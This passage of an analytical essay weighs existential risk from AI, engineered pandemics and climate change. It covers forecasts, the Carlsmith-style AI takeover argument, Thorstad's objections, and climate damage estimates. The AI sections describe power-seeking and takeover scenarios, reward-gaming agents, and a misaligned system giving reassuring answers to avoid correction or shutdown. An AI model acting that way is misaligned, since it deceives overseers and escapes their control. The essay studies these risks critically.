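by 2100. These forecasts don't concern extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction was about a third of the forecast for catastrophe among experts and a ninth among superforecasters. If similar ratios held here, the 10% for rapid progress would imply a 1–3% chance of extinction. The ratio could be higher for AI, as people at the 2008 conference seem to have thought.

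The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts most often expected a failure of critical infrastructure or a cyberattack on it.

### What the numbers can mean

If probability means reasonable confidence, as it does for Bostrom, a 10% estimate can be right or wrong even for an event that could happen only once, where it can't be a frequency. If two people have the same evidence and one estimates 1% while the other estimates 10%, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, whatever happens later, although neither can look up the reasonable figure.

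We can check estimates of extinction risk indirectly. To be consistent, a person can't rate extinction as more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, because extinction includes that outcome. Forecasters can also earn trust on other questions, if events they give a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. But we don't know whether skill at predicting the next two years carries over to the next eighty.

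The public's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on the answer format. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, estimates were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest ordinary percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since many experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. A commenter replied that even a thousandfold effect would change the results drastically.

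Bostrom argues correctly that a risk that is hard to quantify isn't necessarily negligible, but the difficulty isn't evidence that the risk is large either. He also writes that the value at stake is perhaps the strongest reason to judge existential risk significant. That value can make even a small probability of catastrophe important, but it doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

### When a reassuring calculation may be wrong

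Very low estimates have a weakness that Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg analysed in 2010. Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, and that such calculations have a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake. If there is a mistake, the danger could be almost anything. Say that it would then be one in a thousand. The overall risk is

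0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5,

or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The mistake would account for most of the risk even if it raised the chance of disaster only to one in a million.

The example's weak point is its one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, a figure nobody has calculated. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. A second argument for safety can also lower the estimated risk. In 2002 Bostrom discussed the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, which the best physical theories suggest is impossible. Natural collisions between cosmic rays also involve far more energy, which is a separate reason to think accelerators are safe. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed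 in only one case in 10,000, and the estimated risk in the example would drop to about one in ten million.

High estimates can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe, but it has an even chance of being unsound, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 1% = 25.5%.

Allowing for mistakes therefore raises very low estimates, including any for extinction from climate change, and lowers very high ones. The case for a particular danger also needs a convincing mechanism, because without one there is no way to tell how much risk would remain if an argument failed.

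### Engineered pandemics

The mechanism is easiest to understand for engineered pandemics. Natural diseases have killed millions of people, laboratories can alter pathogens, and someone could release an altered pathogen by accident or on purpose. Ord notes that several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, far faster than was typical for earlier vaccines. Better monitoring for unknown pathogens and cleaner indoor air would also help against a wide range of diseases. But he was disappointed by spending on defences after the pandemic, and he worries that AI will let more people do dangerous work.

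In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. One capability that most of the experts had not expected until 2030 had arrived by early 2025. An epidemic is very far from extinction, which would require a disease to reach and kill even small, isolated groups. Forecasters may disagree so much about extinction because they have good evidence about outbreaks and almost none about whether a disease could kill those last groups.

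### Why AI might take control

The main argument that advanced AI could be an existential threat has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that could take control of the world from humanity if they tried.
2. Some of these systems will try.
3. If some of them try, at least one will succeed, and humanity will never regain control.
4. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe.

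If all four premises are true, AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Few people are certain of all of them, so the argument is most useful for estimating the probability of catastrophe. That probability is 41% (0.8^4) if each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, and 6% if each has a 50% chance.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines a longer version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which covers the period up to 2070. Carlsmith adds that people will have strong incentives to build such systems. He also thinks aligned systems, whose goals match what people want, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.

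None of the premises requires AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. Bostrom and others use the idea of instrumental convergence to explain why a system might seek power. Whatever its goal, a system will usually be better able to achieve it if it has more money and computing power and nobody switches it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test treatments.

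Researchers have seen harmless versions of this problem. One program, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to establish a catastrophic risk from AI. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument therefore has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

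Showing that a system is misaligned doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't threaten anyone. Thorstad thinks the examples with tomatoes and keys depend on very simple programs. He asked GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

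Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example, an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it choose among ten further outcomes. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the eleven outcomes, it will stay on in ten cases out of eleven. The theorem is much more general, but it also relies on counting the ways an agent's values could be rearranged.

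Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. The counting also seems easy to exploit. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states, the same reasoning implies that the agent will enter it in 100 cases out of 110. One could reply that an intelligent agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, but this concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

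His final objection is that developers don't choose an AI system's values at random. There are many ways to harm an old woman trying to cross the road and only a few ways to help her, but that doesn't make most passers-by likely to attack her. How they treat her depends on how they acquired their values, and the theorem doesn't model how an AI system acquires its own.

### How defenders can reply

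The objection to the theorem is strong, but Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o is weaker because it mainly shows that the model knows what people consider right. Ord had already written that language models have absorbed a vast amount of information about human values, and that the remaining challenge is "making them care". A misaligned system might also give reassuring answers because honest ones would lead people to change it or switch it off. Thorstad acknowledges this incentive to deceive, but his short exchange with GPT-4o can't rule out deception.

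Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also stronger than the argument requires. Thorstad defines it as a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents, but premises 2 and 3 require only that some systems try and one succeeds. A defender can therefore accept that most systems will behave well and still worry about an exception. However, people could use the well-behaved systems to help stop the dangerous one, which weakens this reply.

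Other routes to catastrophe don't involve a system that seeks power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists deliberate misuse by people, careless organisations and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. People might also hand more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. In that case, humanity could lose control permanently even if premise 2 were false.

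The arguments for these routes also have gaps. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each stage needs separate evidence, from the first failure to its spread and the lack of any recovery. A case that humanity would go extinct also needs a reason why nobody would survive, even though people live in scattered places and under very different conditions. The paper gives no probability, and while its analysis makes it easier to imagine an AI catastrophe without a hostile machine, it doesn't support any of the percentages in the surveys.

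Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that the danger is zero. Someone could accept all his objections and still put the risk at 1%, which Bostrom would consider serious, though it would be harder to keep Ord's estimate of 10%.

### What recent AI progress changes

When Bostrom wrote about superintelligence in 2002, nobody knew how to build it. In 2024 Ord pointed out that language models were not inherently agents, meaning systems that pursue goals through their own actions, but he expected people to turn them into agents. By late 2026 companies had done so, and AI systems were carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Governments had begun to treat the most capable models as a security matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos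 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026.

This progress makes premise 1 more plausible, and competition between companies supports Carlsmith's claim about incentives. The progress is weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would try to take control, or whether people could stop it. Suppose someone thought premise 1 had a 50% chance of being true, and that if it was, the other three had a 10% chance of all being true. Their estimate of the risk would be 5%. Becoming 90% confident of premise 1 would raise the estimate only to 9%. To reach 30% or 40%, they would also have to change their mind about how AI systems behave or how well people can control them.

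Experts disagree mainly about these other premises. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mostly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and much less in their values or views of current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could already do. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expected countermeasures to develop alongside each new danger, while Yampolskiy thought people would have no second chance if they failed to control superintelligence.

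## What climate change is expected to cost, and its worst cases

Forecasts of warming are much better supported by evidence than forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Physicists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat, and they can check their models against the warming so far, about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times according to Carrier Management (2026). Future policy is harder to predict, so most projections estimate how far temperatures would rise under current policies.

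The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes such a projection every year, and in October 2026 it gave 2.8°C by 2100. This is higher than a middle estimate, because UNEP sees a 66% chance that warming stays below 2.8°C. It also sees a 10% chance that warming exceeds 3.4°C, and temperatures would still be rising after 2100 (Jendrischik, *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, 2026). UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also gave 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C a year earlier. Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses governments' climate policies, projects 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2–3.4°C, in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

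Warming would be lower if governments kept their promises. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.1°C if they meet all their binding targets, and 1.9°C if they also meet the targets they have only announced. But Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that current pledges would cut emissions by only 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, which UNEP now considers the best path still available, requires a 45% cut.

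UNEP's two percentages leave the chance of extreme warming very uncertain. If the possible temperatures in 2100 follow a bell curve that fits both figures, the chance of exceeding 4°C is about 1.6%, and the chance of exceeding 6°C is about one in 4.5 million. If they follow a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, the chance of exceeding 4°C is only slightly higher, at 2.2%, but the chance of exceeding 6°C is about one in 15,000, roughly 300 times the bell curve's figure. The economist Martin Weitzman based a well-known theorem on the difficulty of estimating such extreme risks.

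### From degrees to lost output

Economists convert warming into money with a damage function, a formula that gives the share of output lost at each temperature. One of the best known is in DICE, a model that Nordhaus developed. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) explains how the 2023 version estimates the loss from 3°C of warming. Published studies of particular harms suggest a loss of 1.62% of world output. The modellers add 1% for tipping points and another 0.5%, chosen by judgement, for whatever the studies leave out, which brings the total to 3.12%.

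In DICE the loss grows with the square of the temperature rise, T, so

loss = 3.12% × (T/3)².

| Warming | Loss of world output |
|---|---|
| 1.4°C | 0.7% |
| 2.8°C | 2.7% |
| 4°C | 5.5% |
| 6°C | 12.5% |

The last row shows how much the estimated loss depends on the choice of formula. Nobody has observed an economy in a world 6°C warmer, so the loss of an eighth of output comes only from extending the curve that far.

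Some models estimate the total cost of climate change by adding up separate harms. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) lists many, including failed crops, damaged roads and buildings, deaths from heat, slower work on hot days and factories without enough cooling water. Warming also brings some benefits, such as lower heating bills and fewer deaths from cold. Other economists instead measure how total economic output has responded to temperature in the past.

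Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, describe how modellers calculate the social cost of carbon by running a model twice. The first run projects population, income, emissions, temperature and damage. The second adds a small pulse of emissions in one year. The modellers discount the damage in each run to its present value, subtract the first total from the second, and divide the difference by the number of extra tonnes.

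A rough version needs no computer. Five more years of emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C and add 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). One tonne therefore adds

0.1 ÷ 200 billion = 5 × 10^-13 °C.

The world produces about $110 trillion of goods and services a year. If each degree of warming costs 3% of that, a degree costs $3.3 trillion a year and an extra tonne of CO2 costs $1.65 a year. The warming persists, so over a century the tonne does about $165 of damage. If each degree costs 20% of output instead, the damage is $1,100. This leaves out economic growth, which would raise the damage, and discounting, which would lower it. Both results are still close to published estimates.

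### Why the estimates differ so much

Most studies imply that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by 1–3%. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2026) estimate the loss at more than 20%. In their main scenario, warming reaches 3°C by 2100 and output per person is eventually 53% lower than it would otherwise have been, with a 95% confidence interval of 29–77%. They estimate the social cost of carbon at more than $1,200 a tonne.

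The difference comes mainly from which temperature the studies measure. Earlier studies usually compare countries within the same year. If Kenya has an unusually hot year and Peru does not, economists look at whether Kenya's economy then falls behind. This method filters out anything that affects every country at once, such as an oil crisis, but it also removes much of the effect of global warming, because droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on the oceans and on moisture in the air worldwide as well as on local temperature.

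Bilal and Känzig look instead at unexpected swings in average global temperature, such as those caused by El Niño or volcanic eruptions. In data from 173 countries between 1960 and 2019, a swing scaled to 1°C preceded a gradual fall in world output per person that reached 14% after six years. The same procedure applied to local temperatures gave a social cost of carbon of $149, about an eighth of their estimate using global temperature, so their high figure doesn't come from an unusually low discount rate.

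But there is only one global temperature record, which makes it hard to rule out coincidences, such as a warm spell that happened to precede a recession with other causes. Kopits and colleagues leave the study out of their comparison for this reason. Bilal and Känzig answer that their result survives when they control for recessions, interest rates and commodity prices, and that it also appears in records going back to 1860. They still have to extrapolate from small, mostly temporary natural swings to a large and lasting rise. Their estimate also implies that people today would be more than 20% richer if the world had not warmed since 1960, a loss so large that economists might be expected to have noticed it. Bilal and Känzig reply that the loss built up too slowly to stand out from the ordinary ups and downs of the economy.

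Researchers also disagree about whether economies catch up after a hot year. Suppose that a heatwave costs a country 1% of its output. If output returns to its old path the following year, the loss ends there. If growth instead resumes at its old rate from the lower level, output stays 1% below that path, and a lasting rise in temperature widens the gap every year. Cutting annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, roughly what one set of studies implies for 3°C of warming, would leave output 36% lower after 75 years than it would otherwise have been. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares six damage functions, four of which reduce the level of output and two its growth.

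Recent studies of the United States fall in between, suggesting that the effect lasts for some years and then fades. Kopits and colleagues find that projected losses are much smaller if the effects are assumed to be even slightly less than permanent. When they applied the same assumptions about population, emissions and climate to several such studies, the projected loss of American output in 2100 was between 0.4% and 3.4%.

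### The retracted *Nature* study

In December 2025, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research retracted a widely quoted high estimate of the cost of climate change. Their study, published in *Nature* in April 2024, projected that climate change would lower world income by 19% by 2049, a loss of $38 trillion a year. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) confirms the retraction and their plan to submit a new version.

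Retraction Watch (2025) describes two problems that critics had found in the study. Anomalies in the figures for Uzbekistan raised the projected loss of global output by 2100 from about 23% to 62%, according to the magazine Eos. Christof Schötz, who also works at the Potsdam Institute, showed that the study had treated regions with closely linked economies as independent evidence, which made the result look more certain than it was.

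Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%* reports that the revised estimate of the mid-century income loss is 17%, but its range has widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Schötz still thinks the correction ignores many links between regions. The mistake had practical consequences because a forum of central banks had used the study in its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

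The remaining estimates are still far apart:

| Estimate | Scenario | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 | World, 3°C | 3.1% |
| Kopits and colleagues | United States, 2100 | 0.4–3.4% |
| Kotz study without Uzbekistan | World, 2100, high emissions | about 23% |
| Bilal and Känzig | World, 3°C by 2100 | 53% (29–77%) |

These losses are relative to a world without further warming, so they don't necessarily mean people will be poorer than they are now. If incomes grew by 1.5% a year without that warming, they would slightly more than triple from 2024 to 2100. A 53% loss would then leave the average person about 46% richer than in 2024. A 77% loss, the upper end of Bilal and Känzig's range, would leave them 29% poorer.

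### Deaths, and who bears the harm

Measures of economic output leave out most of what matters about a death. Kopits and colleagues estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 does $10–65 of damage to the American economy. Adding the value of lives lost to extreme temperatures and wildfire smoke raises the range to $46–99.

Heat already kills many people. Climate Action Tracker attributes more than 50,000 deaths in Europe to the heat in the summer of 2026. The *Lancet* Countdown, a yearly review by health and climate researchers, estimated in 2025 that heat killed about 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, though many of them would have died in hot weather even without climate change. The Potsdam Institute's *Climate change health risks are accelerating as the global response falls short* (2026) reports that the next edition of the Countdown again found heat deaths rising.

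Forecasts of deaths vary as much as forecasts of output. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea. In 2021 Daniel Bressler calculated that it would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100, mostly in the later decades. He assumed warming of 4.1°C, well above what UNEP now expects. The net effect also depends on how many people can afford air conditioning and how many deaths milder winters prevent, since cold currently kills several times as many people as heat.

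Bressler's total is almost the same as the 82 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of human extinction, counting only people alive today. The deaths from warming would occur over eight decades, mostly among people not yet born.

The Potsdam Institute says in its statement on the retraction that the worst damage in the revised analysis is still in regions with low incomes and low past emissions. Bilal and Känzig also find larger losses in warm and poor countries, though their comparison between countries is imprecise. World totals don't show this pattern because they add up losses in dollars. When a farmer who earns $1,000 a year loses 10% of it, world output falls by $100. It falls by $600 when an office worker who earns $60,000 loses 1%, though the farmer suffers far more.

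Scientists are confident that the planet will keep warming until net emissions of carbon dioxide fall to about zero, that sea levels will keep rising long afterwards, and that dangerous heat will become more common. They are much less sure how far people will adapt, or how a given temperature will affect incomes. Estimates of economic losses as far apart as 3% and 53% rest on the same physics. Neither estimate is much help in judging whether climate change could end civilisation, because economists fit damage functions to data from years without such a collapse.

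### Could warming destroy humanity's prospects?

In 2002, Bostrom classed moderate warming as endurable, and the only climate outcome he listed as an existential risk was a runaway greenhouse effect. Researchers have since studied that possibility and several slower ways climate change could cause disaster.

In a **runaway greenhouse**, the Earth would keep heating until its oceans boiled away. A warmer surface normally gives off more heat to space, which stops the warming. But warm air also holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and a steamy enough atmosphere would cap the amount of heat that could escape. The runaway would happen if the Earth absorbed more sunlight than that cap allowed. Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson reviewed the physics in 2012 and concluded that adding carbon dioxide is unlikely to cause this even in principle. They expect it to happen in about two billion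 years, when the Sun is brighter. They could not completely exclude a jump to some much hotter climate, because physicists understand clouds in hot, wet atmospheres poorly. The Earth's past is reassuring, because mammals flourished about 50 million years ago, when the planet was more than 10°C warmer than in pre-industrial times.

Extreme warming could make some regions too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. People cool themselves by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with a wet-bulb thermometer, whose bulb is wrapped in a damp cloth. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C for long, even resting in the shade. They calculated that some regions would start to pass this limit at about 7°C of global warming, and that at 11–12°C the affected area would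 include the places where most people now live. Later laboratory tests found that even young, healthy adults begin to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C, so outdoor work becomes deadly at lower temperatures than the original limit implies. Ord notes that many coasts and highlands would stay below the limit even under extreme warming, so the heat could force billions of people to move without making the whole planet uninhabitable.

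**Failed harvests.** Andrew Hultgren and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each degree of warming lowers world food production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of what a person needs, after accounting for how farmers adapt. A rise from today's 1.4°C to 2.8°C would lower production by about 170 calories. The world could make this up by feeding less grain to animals or farming further north, though poor people would still suffer from higher prices. The average also hides bad years. The more worrying case is that harvests fail at the same time in several of the regions that export most of the world's grain, and governments then ban exports to protect their own citizens. That could cause a terrible famine, but it would be existential only if it also prevented the survivors from ever rebuilding.

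**Tipping points.** Some parts of the climate may change abruptly, or go on changing by themselves, once warming passes a threshold. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues assessed sixteen of these tipping points in 2022 and thought that several, including the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, become likely at around 1.5°C of warming. Even after passing their thresholds, the ice sheets would take many centuries or millennia to melt, and thawing permafrost would probably add only tenths of a degree to global warming. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and colleagues found in a simulation that the low clouds that shade much of the subtropical ocean could break up if carbon dioxide rose above about 1,200 parts per million, adding roughly 8°C. The current level is less than 440, and present policies would not bring it near 1,200 this century.

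Warming might also do its worst damage by leading to war. In a 2019 study by Katharine Mach and colleagues, eleven specialists on armed conflict within countries estimated, on average, that 4°C of warming would have about a 26% chance of substantially raising the risk of such conflict, compared with 13% for 2°C. They also agreed that poverty and weak government have mattered much more than climate so far. Civil wars rarely threaten humanity as a whole, so the existential danger depends on whether drought, migration or a dispute over a shared river would draw nuclear powers into war. Nobody has good data on how likely that is.

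### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued that scientists had neglected these extreme cases. They pointed out that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, say much less about warming above 3°C than its probability would justify. They gave no probability of extinction. They asked for research into it, and offered four reasons for thinking that the risk deserves attention:

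- Changes in climate have contributed to the fall of past societies and to mass extinctions of other species.
- Warming could set off other catastrophes, such as wars or epidemics.
- Crop losses, debt, migration and political unrest could combine until many systems fail together.
- A hotter world might be less able to recover from some other disaster.

The last reason connects with Bostrom's definition. A nuclear war might leave enough survivors to rebuild in a mild climate but not in one with failing harvests. Humanity's recovery would then depend on the climate, even though the war had killed most of the victims. Kemp and his colleagues also warn that if people cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, most of the warming that the particles had offset would return within a few years.

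Historical collapses are weaker evidence than they may seem. Societies that depended on one river or one set of fields had few ways to replace a lost harvest, whereas modern countries can trade, store food and breed new crops. But modern countries also depend more on each other, so a failure in one might spread further.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They argued that researchers already pay too much attention to extreme scenarios, because so many studies assume very high emissions that no longer look plausible. *Climate Endgame* itself assumes high emissions, along with rapid population growth, when it projects that by 2070 two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today. Burgess and his co-authors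 also worried that apocalyptic stories harm young people's mental health.

Kemp and his colleagues replied that catastrophic risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Even a thousand papers on crop yields under high emissions can leave out famine, war and collapse. Lower emissions could still lead to high temperatures, since the climate may respond more strongly than scientists expect. They also saw little evidence that studying bad outcomes makes people give up.

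The latest projections partly support each side. Burgess and his colleagues were right that the highest emissions scenarios had become unlikely, as the fall in UNEP's projection suggests. But if there is a 10% chance of warming exceeding 3.4°C, research into warming above 3°C concerns a realistic possibility. Kemp and his colleagues mainly claimed that such warming deserves more research, which is much easier to show than that it is a large source of existential risk.

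### One in a thousand, or less

Ord estimated the existential risk from climate change at one in 1,000. He examined the ways it could directly cause an existential catastrophe and found none that would clearly end humanity's prospects, but he kept a small probability because scientists know so little about extreme warming. Since then, the highest emissions scenarios have become less plausible. In 2021 the IPCC also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, which went from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

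John Halstead, a researcher who had advised donors on climate charities, gave lower estimates in his report *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022). He built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above one in 100,000 over all time. For indirect effects such as war, his best guess was also about one in 100,000, and he struggled to get above one in 1,000. His reasons, many of them given above, were that the Earth has been far hotter in the past, crops can grow in a wide range of climates, and people will probably be richer and better equipped by the time the worst warming arrives.

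Critics object that such estimates cover each danger separately and leave out how the dangers interact. Simon Beard and colleagues argued in 2021 that climate change contributes to catastrophe mainly by straining food supplies, ecosystems and political systems at the same time. On this view, the risk can't be judged by asking whether heat or hunger alone could kill everyone, because they could act together.

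A simple calculation shows why the objection matters. If warming made the rest of Ord's one-in-six total risk just 0.6% larger than it would otherwise have been, it would add

0.006 × 1/6 = 0.001,

which equals his whole direct estimate. Someone who accepted Ord's high figures for AI and pandemics would therefore need to believe only that warming makes the world very slightly worse at handling them. Under the superforecasters' total of 1%, warming would have to make the other risks about 10% larger to add the same amount.

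The objection applies more to Ord's number than to his book, where he separately discusses "existential risk factors", conditions that raise the danger from other causes, and says that climate change may be one. Halstead did try to count indirect effects. His critics can say that his guess is too low, but they have not produced a better-supported figure. It is very hard to estimate how often a drought would lead to a nuclear war, even though it is easy to describe how one might. Some indirect effects could also reduce risk. Climate agreements may give rival governments practice in cooperating, and adaptation may leave societies better prepared for other disasters.

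If most of the danger comes from indirect effects, the size of the risk is also little help in choosing a remedy. Cutting emissions would reduce the chance of a war that began with a failed harvest, but so would food reserves or a reliable line of communication between two nuclear powers.

### Many small harms that add up to ruin

Bostrom returned to the climate in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technologies that would devastate civilisation unless governments became much better at preventing dangerous actions. Some of his examples involve a single destructive person or a nervous government with nuclear weapons. In another, which he calls "worse global warming", nobody needs to intend harm. He asks readers to imagine that the climate had turned out to be far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. Billions of people driving, heating their homes and buying steel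 would each do a tiny amount of harm, which would add up to a catastrophe.

The social cost of carbon shows why nobody would stop. Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of about $80 to avoid a tonne of emissions. Suppose that the tonne would do $1,200 of damage, spread evenly over 8.2 billion people. Preventing it is clearly worthwhile for the world, but each person's share of the damage is

$1,200 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ $0.00000015.

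Anyone who pays the $80 gets back far less than a cent. If the damage were a hundred times greater, the person's share would still be trivial.

Large countries have a stronger incentive to cut emissions than individuals do, because they suffer more of the damage. On conventional estimates, the United States would lose money if it cut emissions on its own. If Bilal and Känzig are right about the damage, it would gain, even counting only its own benefits. Worse warming could therefore make cooperation somewhat easier among the biggest emitters, though small countries would still be tempted to leave the cuts to others.

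In that paper, Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation lower than existential catastrophe, at something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. Bilal and Känzig's 53% loss may not meet that threshold, because it is measured against what output would have been with future growth. The world economy in their scenario could still be larger than it is today.

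The thought experiment shows that humanity did not choose how sensitive the climate would be to emissions, and that the institutions which have let emissions rise for decades would not have coped with a much more sensitive climate. It is not a forecast about the real climate. To protect against this kind of danger, Bostrom prefers stronger global governance, so that countries can enforce limits on one another. MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government that entrenches authoritarian control is a reason to be careful about that remedy.

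### Damage that lasts for millennia

Climate change is a problem for the distant future as well as the present, although people often contrast it, as a present problem, with technological risk, as a distant one. Within a few centuries, the oceans and plants absorb much of the carbon dioxide people emit, but the geochemist David Archer and colleagues estimate that 20–35% stays in the air after that. Chemical reactions with rocks remove the rest over tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Even if all emissions stopped, temperatures would fall only slightly over the following thousand years.

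Ice responds more slowly still. The IPCC projects that if warming peaks at 2°C, the sea will rise by 2–6 metres over the next 2,000 years and continue rising afterwards. At 5°C, the rise over the same period would be 19–22 metres, enough to submerge many of the world's largest cities. People would have centuries to move, so few would have to die, but they would lose their cities. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, hardly any of this loss would count in a social cost of carbon. Someone who rejects pure impatience has to count more of it, for the same reason they count distant generations in Bostrom's argument.

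Technological risk also involves both near and distant harm. An engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could kill people alive now, but most of the value that humanity would lose if it did not survive lies in the far future. With both climate change and technological risk, people act within decades and the consequences last for thousands of years.

Later generations could undo some of the warming. UNEP's lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C assumes that people remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, more than five times the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions. UNEP is unsure whether they can. Removing the gas would not bring back extinct species, and an ice sheet might take millennia to regrow. But even very long-lasting damage differs from human extinction, because people would still be there to adapt and repair what they could.

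## Setting a rare catastrophe against a steady loss

Much of the harm from warming is moderate and nearly certain, whereas a technological catastrophe is unlikely but would be disastrous. Suppose that everyone consumes one unit of goods and services a year, and compare a sure loss of 5% with a 1% chance of losing 90%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, though the Stern Review gave 5% as the low end of its estimate for unchecked warming. A 90% loss would amount to the collapse of modern civilisation.

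In plain money the sure loss is worse, since 1% of 90% is only 0.9%. But the survivors of a collapse would have very little, so each pound would matter more to them. Economists allow for this with η, the same measure of relative risk aversion that they use in discounting. If C is consumption, their usual formula for well-being is

U = C^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η), or ln C when η is 1.

When η is 2, an extra pound is worth a hundred times as much to someone living on a tenth of normal consumption. The sure loss then lowers well-being by

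1/0.95 − 1 = 0.053,

and the rare loss lowers expected well-being by

0.01 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 0.09.

The rare loss is now the worse of the two. The last column below gives the sure loss that would be exactly as bad as the 1% chance:

| Relative risk aversion | Sure 5% loss | 1% chance of a 90% loss | Equivalent sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain money) | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.051 | 0.023 | 2.3% |
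| 2 | 0.053 | 0.09 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.495 | 29% |

The ranking reverses at an η of about 1.6. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), the economist Robert Pindyck reports that research in macroeconomics and finance puts η between 1.5 and 4. The rare loss is therefore worse over nearly all of that range.

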